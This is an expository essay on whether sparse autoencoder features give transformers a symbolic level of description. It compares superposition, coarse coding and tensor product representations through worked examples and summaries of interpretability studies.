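# Whether Sparse Dictionary Features Restore a Symbolic Level of Description in Transformers

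## Transformer activations and how sparse autoencoders decompose them

A transformer is the type of neural network used in large language models. As it processes text, it turns each word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, and a single number in the list rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, far simpler network that researchers train to rewrite each list as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Many of these items seem to correspond to something recognisable. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reproduce labels such as "Byzantine Empire", "Meningitis symptoms" and "Two-digit numbers in the 10-20 range".

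In 1988 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued that neural networks cannot be described completely and exactly in terms of everyday concepts, and that accounts of them as manipulating symbols are only approximations. An SAE dictionary appears to be the kind of description Smolensky thought impossible, though whether it is depends largely on what a transformer computes and what researchers train the SAE to do.

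### What a transformer computes

Text enters a transformer as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a vector called its embedding. The embedding is the starting point of the residual stream, the activation vector that every layer reads from and adds to. An activation vector is the list of numbers a transformer holds at one layer for one token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives its length as hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

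The stream passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define the stream as a running sum. In slightly simplified notation:

r_i = r_(i−1) + a_i + m_i

Here r_i is the residual stream after block i, a_i is the output of that block's attention layer, m_i is the output of its MLP layer, and r_0 is the embedding. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the final vector is the sum of the embedding and all the layer outputs. A final matrix turns that vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next.

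Attention layers carry information from one token position to another. Each layer has several heads working in parallel. For the current position, a head computes a weight for each position up to that point, transforms the vectors at those positions with a fixed matrix, and adds their weighted sum to the current position's stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a text that has mentioned Aunt Sally and reaches the word "Aunt" again. One part of the mechanism matches this "Aunt" with the earlier one and so locates the word that followed it. Another part copies information about "Sally" to the current position, where it raises the score of "Sally" as the next token.

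An MLP layer processes each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, puts the sum through a nonlinear function that cuts off or shrinks negative values, and adds to the stream a fixed vector multiplied by the result. In many current models, a neuron multiplies two such sums, only one of which goes through the nonlinear function. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have already written to the stream therefore outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one, so they cannot each have their own dimension.

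Layers read from and write to the residual stream through matrix multiplication. One could therefore rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices to match, and get a model with identical outputs. This means there is no more reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to be meaningful than any other direction. MLP neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which ties the computation to those coordinates. Researchers initially hoped that neurons and attention heads would be the units in which to understand a network, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recount in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

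### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the vision model Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not all at right angles to one another.

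Besides crowding, the training loss itself can lead a neuron to have several meanings, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation. Imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of context, A to D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but must split its probability evenly among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so minimising the loss favours the neuron with two meanings. The same team also trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and still did not get cleanly interpretable neurons. They concluded that redesigning the network would not help, and looked instead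 for better units inside networks that were already trained.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE conducts that search. The method assumes, as Peng and colleagues put it, that a single sentence touches on very few of the many concepts a whole body of text may cover. Researchers run the transformer over a large corpus, record its activation vectors at one site, and train the SAE to turn each vector x into a short list of active features and then rebuild x from that list. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper for a large public collection of SAEs from Google, writes these two steps as follows:

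f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The upper line is the encoder. If x has n entries, the matrix W_enc has M rows, with M much larger than n. Each row acts as a detector. The encoder multiplies each row by x to get one number, then adds the matching entry of the bias b_enc. The function σ then sets every value that does not exceed a threshold to zero. The result is f(x), a list of M nonnegative numbers, nearly all of them zero.

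The lower line is the decoder, which turns the list back into an activation vector. Column i of W_dec is a direction d_i in the transformer's activation space. The decoder multiplies each direction by its activity f_i, adds up the results, and adds a fixed offset:

x̂ = b_dec + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_M d_M

The dictionary is the full set of directions, and a feature is one direction d_i together with how active it is on a given token. Many authors call this a "latent" instead. McDougall and colleagues use that word to distinguish the directions an SAE has learned from the conceptual features that researchers suppose the language model contains. Researchers disagree about whether the two coincide.

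Training adjusts the matrices and biases so as to make a loss small on average:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The squared error ‖x − x̂‖² raises the loss when the features fail to reproduce the transformer activation x. The sparsity penalty S(f) raises the loss when many features are active. In early SAEs, this penalty was the sum of the feature activities (the L1 norm), while in Gemma Scope 2 it depends on the number of nonzero features (L0). The coefficient λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty relative to the squared error, and Leask and colleagues note that a higher λ increases both sparsity and reconstruction error.

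Without the sparsity penalty, the dictionary would be arbitrary. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, considers two features that are both active on every token. The pair can be rotated within the plane they span and still reconstruct the activation vectors equally well, so neither direction need have a stable meaning. If most tokens activate only one of the two features, most rotations would make both active on those tokens, which the penalty discourages. The penalty does not discourage rotations in this way when the features always occur together, and Zhao points out that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them.

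Sparsity also makes the problem solvable. When M is larger than n, recovering M activities from n numbers has no unique answer unless most of the activities are known to be zero. Even then, solving the problem exactly is computationally intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues tried stronger search methods but settled on the plain encoder above, partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features from the activations that the model itself could not access. An SAE's encoder has roughly the same form as an MLP layer, so the transformer's own layers could plausibly extract the same features from the stream.

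### A worked example

Take an activation vector with three entries, x = (3.2, 3.85, 2), and a dictionary of four directions, each of length 1: d_1 = (0.6, 0.8, 0), d_2 = (0, 0, 1), d_3 = (0.8, −0.6, 0) and d_4 = (0, −0.6, 0.8). Set the biases to zero, let the rows of the encoder be the same four directions, and let σ erase any value below 0.5. Multiplying x by the four rows gives 5, 2, 0.25 and −0.71. Only 5 and 2 clear the threshold, so f = (5, 2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns

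x̂ = 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2).

The reconstruction error is x − x̂ = (0.2, −0.15, 0), with a squared length of 0.0625. If d_1 stands for basketball and d_2 for a person's name, one could describe the token as a name in a text about basketball, plus a small remainder. The second entry of x alone would be much less informative, because three of the four directions contribute to it.

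In this example the remainder is itself a feature, so adding d_3 with an activity of 0.25 rebuilds x exactly. Whether adding it lowers the loss depends on λ. Suppose the penalty is λ times the number of active features. At λ = 0.1, two features give a loss of 0.0625 + 0.2 = 0.2625 and three give 0 + 0.3 = 0.3, so two features give the lower loss. At λ = 0.05, the losses are 0.1625 and 0.15, so three features give the lower loss, even though x is the same. The number of features active on a token therefore depends partly on the transformer and partly on a choice made by whoever trains the SAE.

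### Settings and variants

The person training an SAE mainly chooses the dictionary size, or width, M, which is the number of features available, and the average L0, which is the average number of features active per token. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a transformer with a single block and 512 neurons. They tried dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and did most of their analysis on one of 4,096. Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, 2025), released in December 2025, covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its SAEs have from about 16,000 to about a million features, with a target of 10 to 150 active at a time. In a dictionary of 256,000 features with 50 active, about one in five thousand is active on a typical token.

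Researchers choose both numbers, since neither comes from the transformer. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that an SAE trained with an incorrect L0 learns incorrect features.

SAEs also differ in how they enforce sparsity. A JumpReLU SAE uses a threshold, as in the example above, but learns a separate one for each feature. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active features. According to *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), the penalty in JumpReLU can only steer that number towards a target.

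A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder architecture as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. It can therefore serve as a sparse substitute for one step of the network's computation, whereas an SAE describes a state of the network. Cross-layer transcoders jointly approximate the MLP layers of many blocks.

Hierarchical SAEs are designed to learn general and specific features together. The best known, the Matryoshka SAE, trains several nested dictionaries at once, and the smallest must reconstruct the activation vector using only its own features. In a toy test in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a plain SAE's general feature stopped activating whenever a related, more specific feature was active, but the Matryoshka SAE's general feature still activated. *Tree SAE* (2026) argues that earlier hierarchical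 designs still learn their features independently and cannot show which specific features belong under which general ones.

### The question

The case against using neurons as the unit of analysis has become less clear since 2023. Arora and colleagues tested how many MLP neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to match a verb to a singular or plural subject. With the remaining neurons held at their average values, about 200 were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, so neurons give about as compact a description of this task as SAE features do. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many features in 13 public transcoders closely track a single neuron. Such features are a minority of the dictionary but account for around half of all feature activity in the later layers. Neurons were also about as easy to interpret as transcoder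 features when the comparison used only the strongest activations, but clearly harder to interpret over the full range of activations.

Learned dictionaries still pick out fine-grained concepts that single neurons miss. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron did so in almost none. Even so, describing neurons as meaningless and features as meaningful exaggerates the difference.

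An SAE's loss function rewards close reconstruction and few active features. It has no term for meaning, and ordinarily none for what later layers do with a direction, although McDougall and colleagues briefly retrained a few of their SAEs to preserve the model's predictions as well. Bricken and colleagues saw an advantage in leaving out downstream effects, since researchers can then use them as an independent check on a feature. They also asked whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They took no side, but finding similar features in different models suggested to them that features have some existence beyond any one model.

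If the features in an SAE's dictionary are what the network represents, have researchers found a level of symbols under the neurons? A symbol, in Smolensky's sense, refers to something and is also an item that symbol manipulation operates on. A direction that is active for the Byzantine Empire may well refer to it, but could do so without being manipulated as a symbol.

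## Superposition, distributed coding and tensor products compared

The feature directions in an SAE's sum have no order, which makes it harder to treat them as symbols. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same three words but mean different things, so a symbolic description has to include who loves whom. The way the network spreads information over its units determines whether an activation vector contains that information and whether a list of active features would reveal it.

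The simplest option is to give each item its own unit, which Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, calls the "local representation" hypothesis. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of SAE features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, describes superposition as a subtype of distributed representation. Coarse coding and tensor product representations are also distributed, but overlap between two patterns means something different in each of the three schemes.

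### Coarse coding

Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart gave the classic account of distributed representations in 1986, in a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing*. They discuss coarse coding, among other schemes, in which each unit responds to a broad range of values and the ranges of different units overlap. A single active unit indicates the value only roughly, but the combination of active units can specify it precisely.

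Suppose a network has to record where a dot lies on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. A local code needs 10,000 units, one per cell. A coarse code can cover the grid with squares of 10 by 10 cells, one unit per square, then add nine more coverings, each shifted one cell diagonally from the last. The dot activates one unit in each covering, and together those ten units identify its cell exactly. This code needs just under 1,200 units.

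Dots in neighbouring cells of the same row share nine of their ten units. Dots five cells apart share five, and dots ten or more cells apart share none. Overlap therefore measures similarity and produces generalisation. If a later unit learns to respond to one dot by giving equal weight to its ten units, it will respond at nine-tenths strength to a dot in the next cell of the row. However, the code can lose information when dots are crowded. If two dots lie two cells apart in a row, a third dot between them activates no new units, so the code cannot distinguish two dots from three.

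### Superposition

In the standard picture of superposition, overlap is a cost that the network accepts in exchange for room. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn to pay it when features are sparse. Their toy network receives a list x of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into a vector h of only m numbers and then recover it:

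h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column W_i of matrix W is the direction for feature i, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

Substituting the first line into the second shows where interference comes from. Before the bias and the ReLU, the network's reading of feature i is

W_i · h = x_i ‖W_i‖² + Σ_(j≠i) x_j (W_i · W_j)

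The first term is the value the network needs to recover. Each term in the sum is interference from another active feature, equal to that feature's activity times its dot product with W_i. Directions at right angles do not interfere because their dot product is zero, but in m dimensions at most m directions can all be at right angles to each other.

Without the ReLU, the trained network kept the m most important features and dropped the rest, however sparse the features were. With the ReLU, it did the same for dense features, but as the features became sparser, it stored more of them, at angles other than 90 degrees. When five equally important features were each active 5% of the time, the network arranged them in two dimensions as a regular pentagon.

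The pentagon example shows why sparsity matters. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a dot product of 0.31, and all other pairs are 144 degrees apart, with a dot product of −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the readings for features 1 to 5 are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a bias of −0.31 cancels the small positive ones. The bias also reduces the reading for feature 1, but slightly longer directions compensate for this.

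If features 1 and 3 are both active, their directions add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly along feature 2. The network then wrongly reads feature 2 as active and features 1 and 3 as absent. When each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more of the five coincide on only about 2% of inputs, so the error is rare enough to be tolerable. If each were active half the time, two or more would coincide on 81% of inputs.

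In a larger run with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features settled into small groups, such as pairs of opposite directions, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this neat geometry is at least partly specific to their toy model.

### How many directions fit

High-dimensional spaces have much more room than a plane. No more than d directions in d dimensions can all be at right angles, but the number grows enormously if small dot products are acceptable. If one draws unit vectors at random, the dot product of any two is typically about 1/√d in size, and the chance that it exceeds some tolerance ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). N vectors form about N²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds the tolerance is less than N² e^(−dε²/2). This stays below 1 as long as N is no larger than

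e^(dε²/4)

A set of that many nearly orthogonal directions must therefore exist. With 4,096 dimensions, the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions for a tolerance of 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ for a tolerance of 0.2.

But interference from many features adds up. If k features with random directions in d dimensions are active at strength 1, the total interference on a reading is typically about √(k/d). In 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.11 for 50 active features and 1 for 4,096 active features, when the noise is as large as the signal. A dictionary of a million features is plausible for a vector with a few thousand entries only because so few features are active at once.

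Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks may be noisily simulating much larger, sparser networks in which each feature has its own neuron. If so, a good SAE dictionary would be an approximate list of the larger network's neurons.

### Overlap between related features

Elhage and colleagues mostly studied features that occur independently, but concepts in text tend to occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that interference can be constructive when features are correlated. Their networks arranged features by which ones are active together, so that active features reinforced one another's readings. The networks still used the ReLU to prevent false positives. This arrangement produced clusters of related meanings and circular layouts. Researchers had observed both in real language models but could not explain them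 with the standard account.

*Spectral Superposition* (2026) likewise separates incidental interference from structural interference, in which features share dimensions because the things they represent are related. Structural interference is close to what coarse coding does by design. Two SAE directions may therefore overlap because the network had too few dimensions or because the two concepts are related, and their dot product alone does not show which.

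### Combining features

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, separates superposition from composition, using an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Four colours and four shapes make 16 coloured shapes. A local code uses 16 neurons, one per coloured shape. A compositional code uses eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active at a time. A maximally dense code numbers the coloured shapes in binary and needs only four neurons, each of which takes part in many unrelated patterns. Olah regards this code as pure superposition.

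The two strategies draw on the same limited set of patterns. With m on-off neurons, there are 2^m possible patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2^n patterns, so m neurons can represent at most m such features. If only one item occurs at a time, the same neurons can represent 2^m items. Sparse features lie between these extremes because they combine, but only a few at a time.

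The compositional code, unlike the local code, cannot distinguish a red circle next to a blue square from a blue circle next to a red square. Both scenes activate the neurons for red, blue, circle and square. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. Superposition makes room for more features but does not help with binding, because the sum of "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" is the same for both scenes.

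### Tensor product representations

Smolensky proposed tensor product representations (TPRs) in 1987 as a way for neural networks to hold symbolic structures. One first divides a structure into roles, which are its positions, and fillers, which are the items that occupy them, and assigns a vector to each role and each filler. The tensor product then binds a filler f to its role r by multiplying every entry of f by every entry of r. If f has d_f entries and r has d_r entries, f ⊗ r is a table of d_f × d_r numbers. The representation of the whole structure is the sum of these tables:

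T = f_1 ⊗ r_1 + f_2 ⊗ r_2 + … + f_n ⊗ r_n

This example omits the verb, which is the same in both sentences, and uses two roles, lover and loved. Let John = (2, 1), Mary = (1, 3), lover = (1, 0) and loved = (0.6, 0.8). The sum of the fillers is (3, 4) for both sentences. Adding the role vectors does not distinguish the sentences either, because John + lover + Mary + loved and Mary + lover + John + loved have the same four terms and both sum to (4.6, 4.8).

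The tensor products do differ. With a semicolon between the rows of each table:

John loves Mary: (2, 0; 1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8; 1.8, 2.4) = (2.6, 0.8; 2.8, 2.4)

Mary loves John: (1, 0; 3, 0) + (1.2, 1.6; 0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6; 3.6, 0.8)

Recovering a filler is called unbinding. To find the lover, one multiplies the table by the dual vector of the lover role, which has a dot product of 1 with lover and 0 with loved, so it keeps the lover term and cancels the loved term. Here it is (1, −0.75), since 1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. Multiplying each row of the first table by it gives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2 and 2.8 − 1.8 = 1, which is (2, 1), or John. The second table gives 2.2 − 1.2 = 1 and 3.6 − 0.6 = 3, which is (1, 3), or Mary. The dual vector for loved is (0, 1.25), and it recovers the other person in each sentence.

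In general, if u_j is the dual vector of role j, then

T u_j = Σ_i f_i (r_i · u_j) = f_j

because r_i · u_j is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that exact dual vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many role dimensions as roles. A third role for the verb would break this condition in the two-dimensional example, and unbinding would then be only approximate.

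Multiplying the first table by the role vector for lover, instead of its dual, gives (2.6, 2.8). That is John plus 0.6 times Mary, where 0.6 is the dot product of the two role vectors. This is the same kind of interference as in superposition, but here using the dual vector removes it exactly, without relying on sparsity.

The main drawback of tensor products is their size. A filler can itself be a tensor product, which allows clauses inside clauses, but each level of nesting multiplies the number of entries by d_r. Philosophers also disagree about whether the terms summed in a tensor product representation are genuine constituents.

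A trained network has no reason to lay its activations out as a neat table. Researchers therefore look for a linearly transformed TPR, which flattens the table into a list and passes it through a matrix and an offset:

h = W vec(T) + b

The matrix W can shorten the list. In one of Zhang and McCoy's experiments, it reduced 4,096 entries to 256, so a tensor product can itself be represented in a compressed space. Recovering T from h then requires an approximate inverse of W. Zhang and McCoy found that this often works but had no principled explanation for why.

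| | Coarse coding | Superposition | Tensor product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of overlap | Similarity between items | Usually a cost of sharing space, sometimes a relation between features | Similar fillers, similar roles or both |
| Order and role | Lost, unless units respond to an item and its role together | Lost, unless each feature stands for an item in a role | Kept |
| Growth in size | In k dimensions, ranges w cells wide save a factor of about w^(k−1) over a local code | Capacity grows exponentially with dimensions at a fixed tolerance, if few features are active | Filler dimensions times role dimensions, multiplied again at each level of nesting |
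| Decoding | Exact for isolated items, ambiguous for crowded ones | Approximate, and dependent on sparsity | Exact if the roles are linearly independent |

### Whether SAE features leave out the roles

If every filler in a tensor product representation has the same role r, then f_1 ⊗ r + f_2 ⊗ r = (f_1 + f_2) ⊗ r, and the table contains no more information than the sum of the fillers. An SAE that described a sentence with the features "John", "Mary" and "loving" would give this kind of sum, with the roles left out.

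The features could also encode the roles. John ⊗ lover is a fixed vector, (2, 0, 1, 0) in the example when written as a list. An SAE trained on such vectors could learn one feature for John-as-lover and another for John-as-loved, and the sum of its features would reproduce the tensor product perfectly. But the dictionary would list the two as separate entries, with no indication that both involve John.

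The directions themselves would still carry that relation. The dot product of two bound pairs is the product of the dot product of their fillers and that of their roles:

(f ⊗ r) · (f′ ⊗ r′) = (f · f′)(r · r′)

Likewise, John-as-lover minus Mary-as-lover equals (John − Mary) ⊗ lover, so swapping one person for another in a given role shifts the vector by the same amount in every sentence. A researcher can test for such regularities among a dictionary's directions, even though the SAE is not trained to find them.

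Transformers can also avoid part of the problem because they hold a separate vector for each token position. At the position of "John", the features "John" and "lover" are unambiguous even as a plain sum, because the vector represents no other person. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) closely approximated small transformers that manipulated lists of letters by assuming just one filler-role pair per position. Ambiguity arises when one vector has to summarise several words, as the vector at a sentence's full stop often does. Roles may also be present in one part of a vector and missing from another. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) could read roles from the full residual stream of three models but not from a small subspace proposed for monitoring a model's thoughts.

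*Relational Composition* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) suggests that a network might bind items using arbitrary identifying vectors, much as a cloakroom uses numbered tickets. An SAE could recover these vectors as features, but a search for features with recognisable meanings would miss them.

McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models store every filler-role pair as a separate unit, because this would require an enormous vocabulary of concepts. A large model has room for enough nearly orthogonal directions to represent the pairs, but it would have to learn each one separately. Experiments can test whether models do this.

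### Filler-role structure in trained networks

In 2018, R. Thomas McCoy, Tal Linzen, Ewan Dunbar and Smolensky reported that recurrent neural networks form tensor product representations without being designed to. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and can compress it into a single vector. They trained an explicit tensor product representation to imitate those vectors, then fed the imitations to the network's decoder. If the decoder still produces the right output, the imitation has captured the structure that the decoder uses. Networks trained on artificial sequences passed this test. The evidence was weaker for four models trained on natural sentences, because a bag of words could account for most of their representations and richer roles improved the fit only slightly.

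In the 2026 work, McCoy and colleagues applied the same method to ten recurrent networks that had learned to reverse lists of up to six letters. When the imitations used roles that give each letter's distance from both ends of the list, the decoder produced the correct list at least 99.98% of the time in all ten networks. Imitations that gave every letter the same role performed poorly, so a plain sum of letters was not enough.

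The TPR could in principle learn an unrelated vector for every pair, so a successful imitation does not show that the network builds its pairs from shared parts. To test for shared parts, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs, such as the letter C in third position, when training the imitation, then tested it on sequences containing them. If a network stored each pair as a separate unit, the imitation could match the leftover letters to the leftover positions only by chance, and with three withheld pairs it would be right one time in six.

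The imitations did substantially better than this on vectors taken at the full stops of lists and sentences in seven language models of up to 27 billion parameters. They also did so on every task except arithmetic out of six tested in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. So these vectors must combine fillers and roles systematically, although the models may also store some pairs as separate units.

Zhang and McCoy connected this structure directly to SAEs. They generated all 29,645 sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef" from 77 occupations and five verbs. For each sentence, they took the final-layer vector at the full stop from three language models and the single vector that each of three embedding models produces for the whole sentence. They fitted a TPR with the roles subject, verb and object to each model's vectors, then built an SAE from its parameters without further training. This SAE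 had one feature for each of the 159 possible word-role pairs, such as "actor as subject". For comparison, they trained standard TopK SAEs on the same vectors.

| Model | Variance the TPR explains | Variance the built SAE explains | Variance the trained SAE explains | Feature quality, built SAE | Feature quality, trained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (embedding) | 94% | 93% | 98% | 99.8% | 72.5% |
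| EmbeddingGemma (embedding) | 92% | 97% | 99% | 100.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (embedding) | 90% | 92% | 98% | 99.5% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-8B (language) | 71% | 99% | 97% | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| OLMo-2-13B (language) | 64% | 98% | 98% | 99.3% | 94.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (language) | 74% | 98% | 99% | 99.9% | 97.9% |

Feature quality is the chance that a feature is more active on a random sentence that contains its role-filler pair than on one that does not, so 50% is no better than guessing. The TopK SAEs were trained without the list of pairs, yet many of their features tracked one of the pairs, at least on these sentences.

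The SAEs built from the TPRs explain much more of the language models' vectors than the TPRs themselves do. This is probably largely because an SAE feature can take any positive strength, while a pair in the TPR is either present or absent. The high scores therefore show only that the 159 pair directions cover most of the variation in these vectors, not that a fixed set of bindings reproduces them.

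The experiment's design also favoured features for pairs. The sentences varied only in their subject, verb and object, so there was little else for an SAE to learn. For the language models, Zhang and McCoy selected the trained SAEs whose features best matched the pairs. An SAE trained on ordinary text has far more to represent and may not have any features for actors as subjects.

Zhang and McCoy repeated the test with withheld pairs on the embedding models. Seven occupations never appeared as subjects during fitting, and seven others never appeared as objects. On sentences with these new pairs, the TPRs explained an average of 95% of the variance, compared with 97% for familiar pairs. A dictionary with a separate entry for each pair gives no prediction for pairs that were absent during fitting.

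### Shared structure across linear directions

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) studies OthelloGPT, a network whose feature directions researchers already knew. OthelloGPT is a transformer with eight layers and 512 dimensions, trained on 20 million transcripts of the board game Othello to predict legal moves. The transcripts list only moves, but the network's activations encode the state of the board. Linear probes, which are simple readouts trained on the activations, recover that state with 99% accuracy. They use 192 directions, one for each possible state (empty, current player's piece or opponent's piece) of each of the 64 squares.

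Lee and colleagues treated the squares as roles and the states as fillers. Their TPR probe learns a vector for each square, a vector for each state and a map from the activation vector to a small table B. It scores state c on square s as

score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

The probe also reached 99% accuracy with 52 role dimensions and two filler dimensions. It used 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. Compressing the linear probes to about the same size with a standard method lowered their accuracy to 85%. When Lee and colleagues combined the square and state vectors from their probe and mapped them back into activation space, the results closely matched the independently trained linear directions. A much smaller set of square and state vectors therefore nearly generates all 192 directions.

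High accuracy alone does not show that a TPR probe has found shared structure. In a control experiment, Lee and colleagues gave each of the 192 combinations its own random vector, represented each board as the sum of 64 such vectors, and trained a TPR probe on the result. This probe also reached 99%, even though the vectors had no shared structure. Changing the board state through the TPR probe altered the model's move predictions as intended, with almost no errors, but so did changing it through the linear directions.

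The arrangement of the square vectors is better evidence. About 60% of a square vector's nearest neighbours belonged to adjacent squares on the board. The distances between squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% in the control with random vectors and 3% in another with randomly coloured boards. OthelloGPT's activations therefore contain some of the board's geometry, beyond what the probe and the statistics of the game would produce by themselves.

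Even so, Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT computes tensor products or keeps squares and states in separate parts of its activations. They also had to specify the squares and states in advance. A standard SAE needs no such list, but it would return the 192 square-state combinations as separate features, and researchers would have to work out which ones share a square.

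## Whether features are a new level or the same vectors in other coordinates

Linear probes, tensor product probes and SAEs all redescribe the same activation vectors. New coordinates alone do not create a new level of description, just as a ship stays in the same place whether a navigator gives its position as latitude and longitude or as distance and bearing from a port. But if transformers had a symbolic level all along, hidden by the choice of coordinates, better coordinates should reveal it. An SAE does more than change coordinates, because it also selects one code from many possible ones. That selection could reflect something in the network or only how researchers train the SAE.

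### Rotations and overcomplete dictionaries

A rotation replaces the n coordinates of an activation vector with n others. If R is the rotation matrix, the new coordinates are y = Rx, and x = Rᵀy recovers the old ones exactly. Every vector has one description in each system, and all lengths and angles stay the same. A rotation can make a regularity easier to see without adding or removing information.

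An SAE's dictionary is overcomplete, meaning that it has more directions than the space has dimensions. One vector can then have infinitely many codes. Take three unit vectors in a plane:

d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (−1/2, √3/2), d_3 = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The three feature directions are 120 degrees apart and sum to zero, so adding the same amount t to all three activities leaves the vector unchanged. For example, the codes (1, 0, 0) and (1 + t, t, t) both produce (1, 0). The vector alone doesn't determine which code to use, but a sparsity penalty does. For any t above zero, the second code has three active features instead of one and a total activity of 1 + 3t instead of 1, so both an L0 and an L1 penalty select (1, 0, 0).

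The same reasoning works for every vector in the plane. Subtracting the smallest of the three activities from all of them leaves active at most the two features whose directions lie on either side of the vector. The vector (1, 0.1) gets the code (1.06, 0.12, 0), while (1, −0.1) gets (1.06, 0, 0.12), so a small movement across d_1 turns feature 2 off and feature 3 on. An encoder that follows this rule divides the plane into three sectors and applies a different linear formula in each. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) similarly describes a full-sized SAE as covering a curved surface of activation vectors with flat patches.

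The encoder computes every entry of its code from the activation vector, so even a code with a million entries contains no information that the vector lacks. But the encoder also selects which features are active, which a rotation does not do. A symbolic description needs this selection because it consists of discrete items.

### When the data determine the dictionary

Under some conditions the data leave only one possible dictionary. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved this for codes with at most k active features, starting from vectors that are exact sparse sums, x = Aa. Here A is a matrix whose M columns are the true directions, and a is the code. Their theorem needs two further assumptions:

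- No two different codes with at most k active features give the same vector. Equivalently, every set of 2k columns of A is linearly independent.
- The sample is large and varied enough. It suffices to draw k + 1 random codes for every possible set of k features.

Any other dictionary of M directions that reproduces every vector exactly, using at most k active features per vector, must then be A with its columns reordered and rescaled. This holds for any training method that finds such a dictionary.

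The case k = 2 shows roughly why. Samples that combine features 1 and 2 spread over a plane. Pairs of directions from an alternative dictionary span only finitely many planes, so with enough samples, one of those planes must be this one. The same is true of the plane for features 1 and 3. These two planes meet only along the line of feature 1, and the full proof shows that the alternative dictionary must have a direction along that line.

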